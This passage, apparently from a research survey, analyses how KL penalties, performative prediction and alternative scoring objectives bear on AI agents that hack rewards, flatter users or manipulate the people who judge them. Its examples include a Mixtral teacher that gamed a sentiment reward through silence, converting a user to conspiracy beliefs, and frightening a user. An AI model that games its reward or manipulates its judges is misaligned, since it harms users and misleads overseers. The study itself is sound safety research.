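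The worked example generalizes to any act with prior probability q. In the predictable case, if the act earns Δ more points than the alternatives, its odds at the optimum are q/(1 − q) · exp(Δ/β). *GARDO* (2025) states the corresponding ratio for pairs of pictures from an image diffusion model. Setting the odds to one and solving for Δ shows that the act becomes more likely than not once

Δ > β · ln((1 − q)/q) ≈ β · ln(1/q)

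The threshold is about 4.6β for q = 1% and about 20.7β for q = one in a billion, so an act that is 10 million times rarer needs a score advantage only four and a half times as large. Rarity still matters when the advantage is modest. At β = 1, an advantage of 6 points raises the probability of a 1% act to 80%, but raises that of a one-in-a-billion act to only about one in 2.5 million.

The penalty for departing from ordinary behavior is weak against flattery and persuasion because they are common in human text, such as sales pitches, love letters and job applications. A model trained on that text already gives them a substantial probability, so a small advantage is enough to make them dominant. The penalty is much stronger against unprecedented tampering, such as rewriting the program that records users' ratings.

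The relevant q, though, is the act's probability in the situation at hand, not its share of all human writing. Few texts describe anyone editing a ratings program, but the edit may be quite ordinary for an agent that is already debugging that program and has permission to change it.

Another limitation is that the penalty restricts how far behavior moves, but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied models trained against a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It calls the accepted wrong answers hacks, and bounds the change in their probability by √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. At K = 0.02, the probability can change by at most 10 percentage points. Once K reaches 2, the bound allows any change, and the 80% policy in the worked example has a K of about 3.2.

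Moya and colleagues also proved that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers, because the record would look the same if the hacks were correct and the correct answers were hacks. The argument seems to carry over to a movable judge if developers see only verdicts given after the influence, since they can't tell from those verdicts what the original judge would have approved. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness. With a movable judge, the auditor would have to be someone the agent had not influenced.

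### Scores with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the penalty works when the score is sometimes wildly wrong. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. The paper proves that when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the extreme scores come from errors, that policy may be no better than the original model in true value.

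A policy can raise its average score while staying close to ordinary behavior by producing extreme outputs slightly more often. Suppose an output scores 100,000 by mistake and has a prior probability of one in a million. Raising this probability to one in 10,000 adds about 10 points to the average score, while the KL divergence stays below 0.0004. With heavy-tailed scores, the constant that should make the optimal policy P* sum to one is infinite, so no optimum exists at any KL penalty weight β.

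A more reassuring theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. Under those conditions, if true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises it without limit. But influence over the judge breaks the independence assumption. If the original judge's score counts as the true value, the influencing trajectories in the worked example have an error of 12 and a value of 4, while the honest ones have an error of 0 and a value of 10, so the largest errors occur where the value is lowest.

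Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that optimizing such models can still make answers worse because error and value are dependent. Scores from a thumbs-up button or a five-star scale are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed. If total scores can differ by at most B points, any act with a prior probability below about e^(−B/β) stays less likely than not. Profit has no such bound, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

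### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The protection against unprecedented acts depends on the prior giving them a very low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that it will. A model trained to imitate trusted people only estimates what they would do. In a situation it has not seen them face, a careful imitator can't rule out actions they would never take. An optimizer can then make one of these actions common.

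The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis and favors those with short programs. After an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible score with a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal, and doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting afterward. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

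The proof adds a short exception to each hypothesis about the demonstrator: "after this event, switch to maximizing the score". The exception fits all past data because the event has not yet happened, so a careful imitator must give it some probability.

No real language model works like this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The same base model played the student. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms).

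With 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student gave empty replies, which the scorer rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a conversation contained several silent turns, the base model itself assigned a higher probability to more of them. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

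A policy that always performs an act of prior probability q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the base model, so 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the base model seems to have overestimated how often people do this. It might also overestimate tampering, which would make the one-in-a-billion figure too optimistic. However, the experiment did not involve tampering, and silence is an especially simple pattern for a model to continue.

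Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the correct hypothesis is among those still plausible, the imitator gives no probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The method also wouldn't prevent flattery, since human demonstrators flatter.

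### Long conversations

Cohen and colleagues recommend counting the KL divergence of a whole episode rather than the average per token, and their silent teacher shows why. The agent pays to switch behavior once, but it can collect the benefit at every later step. If influence adds δ points per step for H steps, it passes the threshold when

H > β · ln(1/q) / δ

With β = 1 and δ = 0.1, a 1% switch becomes worthwhile after about 46 steps and a one-in-a-billion switch after about 207. A long enough relationship with a user can therefore justify even a very rare act, provided that the steps after it add little further penalty. The calculation resembles Bob's conversion, in which a single loss led to a lasting gain.

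Influence can also build up without any unusual act. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's replies contain some flattery under the prior, and training raises this to 40%. The KL divergence from the prior is only about 0.023 nats per reply, and an advantage of 0.44β points per flattering reply is enough to produce the change. Over 200 replies, the divergence adds up to about 4.5 nats, nearly as much as making an act with a 1% prior probability certain. By then the user has received about 20 extra compliments, none of which would have seemed strange coming from the original model.

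### Sampling, maximizing and real training

As in the argument over generated faces, it matters whether a system samples or maximizes, because a maximizer takes any advantage, however small, while a sampler's behavior depends on the advantage's size. Suppose influencing the judge earns just 0.1 points more than honesty. At β = 1, the optimal sampler influences the judge 1.1% of the time, barely above the prior. A system that draws 300 trajectories from the prior and picks the highest-scoring one influences the judge 95% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 300 does so.

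*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves a related result about errors in a reward model. If the highest-scoring answer is always picked, the average error in its score can grow without bound as the number of candidates increases. A softmax rule, which favors high scores but does not always pick the highest, keeps the average error finite.

In theory, training with a KL penalty makes a model sample from a target distribution, but training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Starting from eight different random models, KL-penalized training produced more valid outputs but lost nearly all variety. It also moved the models away from the target distribution, although models of the same kind could have come closer to it.

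*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied another departure from the theory. At the exact optimum, two answers with equal scores keep the odds they had under the prior, so any preference for a hack over an equally scored answer should come from the prior rather than from training. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one question can make the same answer more likely for other questions.

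One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a small network on 64 multiplication problems, without a KL penalty to keep it close to its original behavior. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. The number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterward, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and averaged 16% when all of them shared one. The rise to 16% was within the margin of error, but at three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points and increased in all ten runs. When each problem had separate parameters, sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

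Flattery resembles the shared wrong answer because it can win approval on almost any subject. Training may therefore make flattery more common than the formula predicts and suppress a trick that works on only one kind of question. This is an extrapolation from a network with about 100,000 parameters and a fixed checker.

In larger models, the penalty has had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against another model as judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. The weights may have been too small, since at β = 0.1 the threshold for a 1% act is only 0.46 points. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already observed that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

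*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of recent models such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo omit the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. When β is zero, the threshold is also zero, and only the limits of the training process keep the agent near its prior.

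### When the prior itself moves

The calculations so far hold π₀ fixed, but developers replace their models. Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, in which training periodically starts measuring the KL penalty from a newer version of the model. If each round reaches its optimum under the same score, the first multiplies the prior by exp(R/β), the second does so again, and after k rounds the result is

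P_k(τ) ∝ P₀(τ) · exp(kR(τ)/β)

Running k rounds with resets gives the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the worked example with β = 3, the chance of influence rises from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%, the same as after one round at β = 1. Resets needn't be harmful in practice. Ackermann and colleagues found that they led to regions where the reward model was more accurate, and to better results on a summarization task. But their reward model was fixed, so changes in the people it represented could not make it less accurate.

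The prior moves more slowly if a company trains its next model on a mixture of old human text and new conversations. Suppose each new prior is 90% the original and 10% the latest agent's behavior, with β = 3 and the same scores as before. The chance of influence then levels off at about 16%, because text from before the agent's influence remains a fixed share of the mixture.

That calculation leaves out the people the agent has influenced, who also write some of the new text. If flattery has become normal among them, q rises even in conversations that involve no AI. They may also supply the ratings for the next reward model. The "original" judge for that model is then the previous round's altered judge, who gives an influencing trajectory 16 points where the first judge would have given it 4. Training on the initial person's standards no longer holds influence down to 0.0025%, because the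 initial person has already changed.

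## Formal models: predictions that change what they predict

When a company trains a new reward model on ratings from people its last model influenced, it uses data that its own product helped create. The same loop appears wherever people act on predictions. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Prediction that changes the outcomes or people it is about is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the subject its standard mathematical form.

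### Stable models and optimal models

Two symbols change meaning here. In performative prediction, θ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, the numbers that determine what it predicts, rather than a person's cognitive state as in a DR-MDP. The β that appears below is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when someone deploys the model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

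PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data that test them, which gives "the best model" two possible meanings:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A performative optimum has the lowest performative risk, with each rival tested on the data that the rival itself would bring about.

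Anyone with the current data can check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would have reacted to every other model. For this reason, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes optimality as hard to certify.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Before each flip, the model sees a signal X, which is +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

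P(heads) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's base bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on it. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. After a signal of +1, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the model ignores the signal (θ = 0), and more often if the model leans toward heads. After a signal of −1, everything is mirrored.

To find the stable model, suppose that someone has deployed θ. The coin's lean is now μ + εθ, and the model with the lowest squared error on these flips is the one that predicts exactly this lean. Retraining therefore gives

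θ_new = μ + εθ_old

A stable model has to satisfy θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.143.

To find the optimum, write m = μ + εθ for the lean. The average squared error has two parts: the coin's own randomness, 1/4 − m², and the squared gap between the lean and the prediction, (m − θ)². Adding them and substituting for m gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The slope of this curve is zero where 2μ = 2(1 − 2ε)θ, so the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

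| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads after +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the coin before any influence | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model predicts a stronger bias than the coin has. This adds 0.0056 to its error, but it also makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the error due to randomness from 0.2296 to 0.2194. The best way to lower the loss is therefore to change the coin's bias, even though the loss function measures only accuracy.

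### When retraining settles down

Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining on the coin gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and closes in on 0.143. Each round leaves 30% of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model in this way whenever

ε < γ/β

The three symbols measure different kinds of sensitivity:

- ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data distributions differ by at most ε. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)
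- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters.

A change of one unit in the deployed model shifts the data by at most ε. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which, given the loss's curvature, moves the retrained model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the gap between successive models shrinks with every round. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so any ε below 1 is enough.

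Without the condition, retraining can go on forever. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Similarly, a road that is forecast to be clear can become jammed if every driver follows the forecast and takes it.

Strong influence need not prevent convergence if some part of the outcome lies beyond the model's reach. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose that watch time equals the video's quality q plus b times the prediction. With b = 3, plain retraining roughly triples the predictions every round. Adding a penalty on large predictions, with weight δ, changes the update to

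f_new = (q + b·f_old)/(1 + δ)

which converges whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. With δ = 6, the predictions settle at q/4. They are too small, but they rank the videos by quality.

The ranking is preserved only if all videos respond equally to promotion. If a second video of the same quality has b = 0, its prediction settles at q/7, and the video that responds to promotion scores 1.75 times as high. The proof also assumes that q exists. For an agent with a human judge, q would correspond to a part of the person's standards that the agent cannot influence, and no theorem can establish that people have such a part.

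### Settling on the worst model

Convergence doesn't show that the result is good. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this distance can be so large that the guarantee means nothing. In their counterexample, the data consist of a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

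ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the best model for a given z is θ = z. Since z = 0.75θ, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and the model shrinks toward 0, the only stable point. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and highest at 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model in the range.

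The same thing happens in this example for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose opinions look sound to the people who already share them. They propose estimating how different models change the data, then taking that into account when choosing a model. This finds models with lower performative risk, but it also means looking for useful ways to change the data.

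### What an accuracy check misses

Economists debated predictions that change what they predict long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence events and still come true, but they did not show how to find such forecasts.

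*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding predictors that pass a demanding test, multicalibration: events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time, both overall and within each of many subgroups. The method builds on algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated even against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. People who react to forecasts are no harder to deal with than such an opponent. The theorem holds however strongly or abruptly outcomes respond to predictions, but it requires that outcomes have upper and lower limits and that predictions change only the outcomes, not the facts used to make the predictions.

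Someone who saw only the resulting data could conclude that the model has no influence on the data and is, in Perdomo's words, "just a great predictor." The coin's stable model would give the same impression. It predicts 64.3% and the coin lands heads 64.3% of the time, though the figure would be 60% if the model ignored the signal.

A calibrated predictor can also be nearly useless. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, because its small errors cancel out. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and give an average squared error of 0.01.

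An auditor who checks only accuracy may reward the wrong model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them. If the follow-up works, the patients stay home and the predictions look wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction, the patient may die as a result, which makes the prediction look right.

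Measuring influence requires data from more than one situation. Hospitals could treat some patients without using the model, for comparison, though Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding care on these grounds raises ethical problems. Hardt shows that the record of retraining can be enough. The coin's first three models were 0, 0.1 and 0.13, so the first step was 0.1 and the second 0.03. Dividing the second step by the first gives ε, 0.3, which lets the auditor work out that the base bias is 0.1. The calculation fails if people's responses change over time. It also needs models that are still changing, so an auditor who sees only the stable model, after retraining has converged, cannot use this method.

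### How far a firm can steer people

So far, ε has described how the data respond to a model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned the question around and asked how much a particular firm could change a particular group of people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, set out the ingredients: a population of people u, a set of actions f that the firm could take, and a measure of distance between outcomes. Let z(u) be what person u does if the firm carries on as before, and z_f(u) what the same person does if the firm takes action f. Performative power is then

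P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Suppose a shopping site can swap its first two search results, and the swap changes what 20 of every 100 visitors buy. If a changed purchase counts as a distance of 1 and an unchanged one as 0, the site's power is at least 0.2. It could be higher, since another action might change more purchases.

A firm with little power can do no better than optimize for people as they are, while one with a lot of power can also gain by steering them toward more profitable behavior. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power, that personalization increases a firm's power, and that competition and outside options reduce it. By this reasoning, an assistant that adapts to each user and is hard to leave has more to gain from influence than a search page that looks the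 same to everyone.

Another advantage of power is that researchers can estimate it without a full model of the market. Hardt and colleagues propose measuring the effects of abrupt differences in how platforms display content, such as the cutoff between one position and the next, and treating those effects as lower bounds on power.

Measurements of the whole distribution map are much rarer. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how people responded to a series of deployed models, and collecting one would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers instead tend to invent the response, sometimes combining it with real data. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, combined real credit records with a formula for how applicants adjust their finances. Fybish and Susnjak report that many proposed algorithms have been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data. The theory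 therefore establishes what such loops can do, but there is little evidence of how strong they are in any deployed product.

### A fixed loss and a moving standard

The coin's forecaster changes the coin, but squared error remains the measure of a good forecast, whereas in a DR-MDP the measure changes along with the person. This difference disappears when the data are people's reactions.

Bob, the user whom conspiracy theories turn into a believer, can serve as an example. Let each data point be a pair of ratings from Bob, one for seeing conspiracy theories and one for being left alone. The system has two possible models, one that shows the theories and one that does nothing, and its loss is minus Bob's rating of whatever it does. This loss function never changes. The data do:

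| Deployed model | Bob's rating of conspiracies | Bob's rating of nothing | Best model on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −100 | +10 | Does nothing |
| Shows conspiracies | +100 | −100 | Shows conspiracies |

Both models are stable, since each is the best model for the Bob it produces. The performative risk is −10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing conspiracies, so the performative optimum is to convert Bob. Scoring by Bob's current self over a long horizon gave the same answer in the DR-MDP. The performative risk leaves out even the 100-point loss from the first exposure, because the distribution map includes only the Bob that each model ends up with.

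Whether we treat Bob's taste as part of the scoring rule or part of the data is thus partly a matter of notation, but the choice can hide the problem. If his taste is part of the data, his conversion looks like any other shift in the data, and performative risk automatically uses the converted Bob's ratings. A developer who wants the original Bob's opinion to count has to build it into the loss function.

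The example also shows why the training method matters. If the system starts by doing nothing, retraining will not change that. Retraining goes wrong only if the company tries out conspiracy theories for long enough to convert Bob and then retrains on his new ratings, after which the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Minimizing performative risk directly leads to the conversion even without such a trial. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on live feedback is closer to the direct method, because its training gives it credit for the effects of its own actions. Fybish and Susnjak suggest automatic retraining for music recommenders because it adapts to shifting tastes and converges to a stable profile. That seems reasonable when so little is at stake, but the recommender may have created the listener's stable profile, as it may have created Bob's.

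Bob fits this framework only because he returns to his original outlook when the system leaves him alone. The basic version has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Modeling someone who stays converted requires the stateful version described by Kehrenberg and colleagues, in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. They also describe work on performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes both how the environment behaves and how it rewards the agent. This is close to a DR-MDP, except that the reward in performative reinforcement learning depends on the policy rather than on an explicit model of a person's mind.

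### When users' tastes follow the model

Image generators and their users can form such a loop too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a company that shows users several outputs at a time, trains its next generator on the ones they pick, and repeats. Users tend to pick outputs that match their preferences for features such as color or tone. After each round, their preferences move part of the way toward the new generator's average output, so the training data and the users' standard change together.

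If the company trains only on the outputs that users picked, the generator can end up producing a single kind of output, with users preferring that kind. Wei and colleagues prove that any kind with distinctive features can win if it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's output and the users' preferences. They call this "winner lock-in". Users would end up satisfied, but they would have been just as satisfied if a different kind had won.

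With enough reference data (real examples that stay the same from round to round) mixed in, the system converges to one equilibrium from any starting point, so an early lead no longer decides the result. Old human text likewise limited influence in the earlier calculation for retrained language models.

It is less clear how much reference data is enough. The proof relies on a bound for how much one round of user choices can magnify a difference between two generators. When users are at most about seven times as likely to pick their favorite kind of output as their least favorite, the bound is about 139, and a guarantee based on it would require reference data to make up more than 99% of each training set. But the bound is too cautious, since it would require more than 80% even if users picked at random and magnified nothing. Wei and colleagues also tested the theory on small image and text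 generators and report results that agree with it. They assume that preferences drift, and experiments with people would be needed to measure how quickly real users' tastes follow a generator.

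## Formal proposals: judges the agent has no reason to influence

The developer of a guided image generator can keep the judge fixed by freezing the judge's weights, but can't do the same to a human user. The developer of an agent that works among people therefore has to look for an objective under which the agent gains nothing by changing whoever judges it. Some proposals specify which version of a person, at which point in time, does the scoring. Others identify the causal paths from the agent's actions to its reward and remove those that pass through the judge.

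### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP, the decision model in which an agent can change a person's reward function. They work out the best policy under each objective for several small examples. These include two described earlier, Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories after seeing them, and the news reader who is disillusioned by clickbait. A new example is Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Diana, the tired woman whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise, is not listed separately because her problem is mathematically identical to Bob's.

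At the start Bob has his original outlook, Derek his ambition and the reader some trust in the feed.

| Objective | What counts toward the total | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek | Best policy for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person scores it at that moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Honest news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person scores it at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | Honest news |
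| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have scored it at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, as the person would have scored it by then if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, but only for policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news |
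| Myopic reward | The next step only, as the person scores it now | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward function that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | No single total; every possible self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news |

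Real-time reward assumes that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. The argument for final reward is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. But both lead to Bob's conversion, as before.

Initial reward does not depend on any later change of mind, which seems to leave the agent no reason to cause one. But in the news reader example, it favors clickbait. If every step is scored by the reader's initial, trusting standards, clickbait gets 8 points to honest news's 5 for as long as the feed runs, and the total leaves out the reader's later disillusionment.

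Natural-shifts reward scores each step with the reward functions that the person might have had by then without the system, weighted by how likely each one was, so the standard can change as the person matures. If a therapy user would have come to question an unhealthy habit of thought on their own, the objective takes that growth into account. But it gives no weight to growth that needs the system's help. Like initial reward, it also fails in the news example, because a reader who had seen only honest news would still be trusting and would still rate clickbait higher.

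Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence. This protects Bob, Derek and the reader, but in most of the examples it makes inaction the only acceptable policy, so the trainer is never allowed to nudge Diana.

Myopic reward is a horizon of one step, which rules out slow influence but still lets clickbait through.

Privileged reward suits a developer who is sure which version of a person is right. A well-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone still has to choose the version, or work out what an idealized one would say. Even a good choice can lead an agent to push the person away from that version, as Derek's case will show.

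### Asking every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid choosing a self at all. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy π has if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in cognitive state θ would expect to give policy π if that self alone scored every step. ParetoUD accepts a passing policy unless another passing policy does better for at least one self and no worse for any other.

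Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an AI system can talk Taylor into either. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to push Taylor toward either career but offers no way to choose between them.

But ParetoUD doesn't allow the trainer to nudge Diana, however grateful her energized self would be, because her tired self values H nudges at −100H and no nudges at 10H. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Taylor's case shows that it can permit action, but only when all of a person's selves prefer the same change to the status quo, which is when influence is least controversial anyway.

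### The poet, and a man who should drink more water

Derek's story is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to become one, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he is averse to that life.

Suppose that the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each year as a poet and 0 to any other year. Over ten years, a life in poetry earns 100 points under initial reward and the alternative earns none, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him. But Derek the poet gives each of those years −10. The agent has served his original preferences by replacing them with contrary ones, and he is miserable. Carroll and colleagues show that this misery can be arbitrarily large, because the total ignores how the later Derek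 feels.

The best policy under final reward is stranger: it pushes Derek into poetry until the last step and then stops. By the end he has left life as a poet, which he disliked, and regained his ambition, so he admires poets again when his final self scores the whole sequence.

Derek's change of heart is a side effect, since the assistant would do just as well if he enjoyed poetry. In another example, an AI system gets its result by changing what a person wants. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, up from −1, so frightening him increases the initial reward. His frightened self scores it at −5, because he still falls short of his aim and now worries as well.

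ParetoUD allows the same scare. Each of the man's selves judges a policy by its own target, and all of them prefer that he drink two units rather than one. None of their scores includes the anxiety that a different self would feel.

### Lock-in

Scoring an agent by a person's initial preferences can also cause lock-in, in which the agent keeps those preferences as they were when it learned them. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from writers who worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, and they apply it to a single user.

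If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his reward function, the best policy under initial reward shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he then drifts back to his old outlook by chance, the policy converts him again, whatever he now says he wants. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

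A more everyday example is set in a kitchen modeled on the cooperative video game *Overcooked*. A person and a robot make soup, which takes three onions and one plate per serving, and the person grows fond of whichever job they do. Putting one onion in a pot moves someone who cares only about plates halfway to caring only about onions. A robot that serves the original preference has a reason to block that first onion, even when the person is walking past the pot anyway and the onion would raise the team's score. Under real-time reward, the robot instead has a reason to block the plates until the person learns to like onions, because each soup gives the person three chances to enjoy working with onions and only one to enjoy working with plates.

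Some researchers make a virtue of keeping people's preferences still. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a viewer's tastes as an arrow p of length one and each video as an arrow q of the same length. The viewer's liking for a video is the inner product p·q. Watching it moves the viewer's tastes to

p_new ∝ p + η(p·q)q

so people drift toward what they like and away from what they dislike, at a speed set by η. In this model, high ratings are almost too easy to get, because any mildly liked video will do if the platform repeats it. With η = 0.1, a liking of 0.5 rises to 0.97 after 20 showings. Dean and Morgenstern therefore set the recommender a different target, which is to keep p close to where it began. They prove that a recommender that knows the starting point can approximately manage this by mixing its recommendations, provided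 that the catalogue is varied enough.

In this model, people's tastes change only because of what they watch, so keeping tastes constant means having no influence. Real people's tastes also change for many other reasons, so a platform that kept a teenager's tastes constant for five years would have influenced that teenager a great deal.

### Paths from action to reward

All eight objectives start from the scores, whereas Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, start from the causal structure and ask whether the agent could gain anything by controlling a particular variable. They use a causal influence diagram, which has a square node for the agent's decision, a diamond for the utility it maximizes, and round nodes for the other relevant variables. Arrows into the round nodes and the diamond show what can directly affect them, and arrows into the decision show what the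 agent knows when it acts. The arrows never form a loop.

In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to maximize clicks. Its diagram contains two routes to the reward:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions → clicks

Serving people what they already like works through the direct route. Polarizing them so that they click more predictably works through their opinions.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive over a variable X by supposing that the agent could set X as though it had made a different decision, while everything else still followed from its actual decision. The agent has the incentive if this would change its expected utility. For problems with a single decision, they prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

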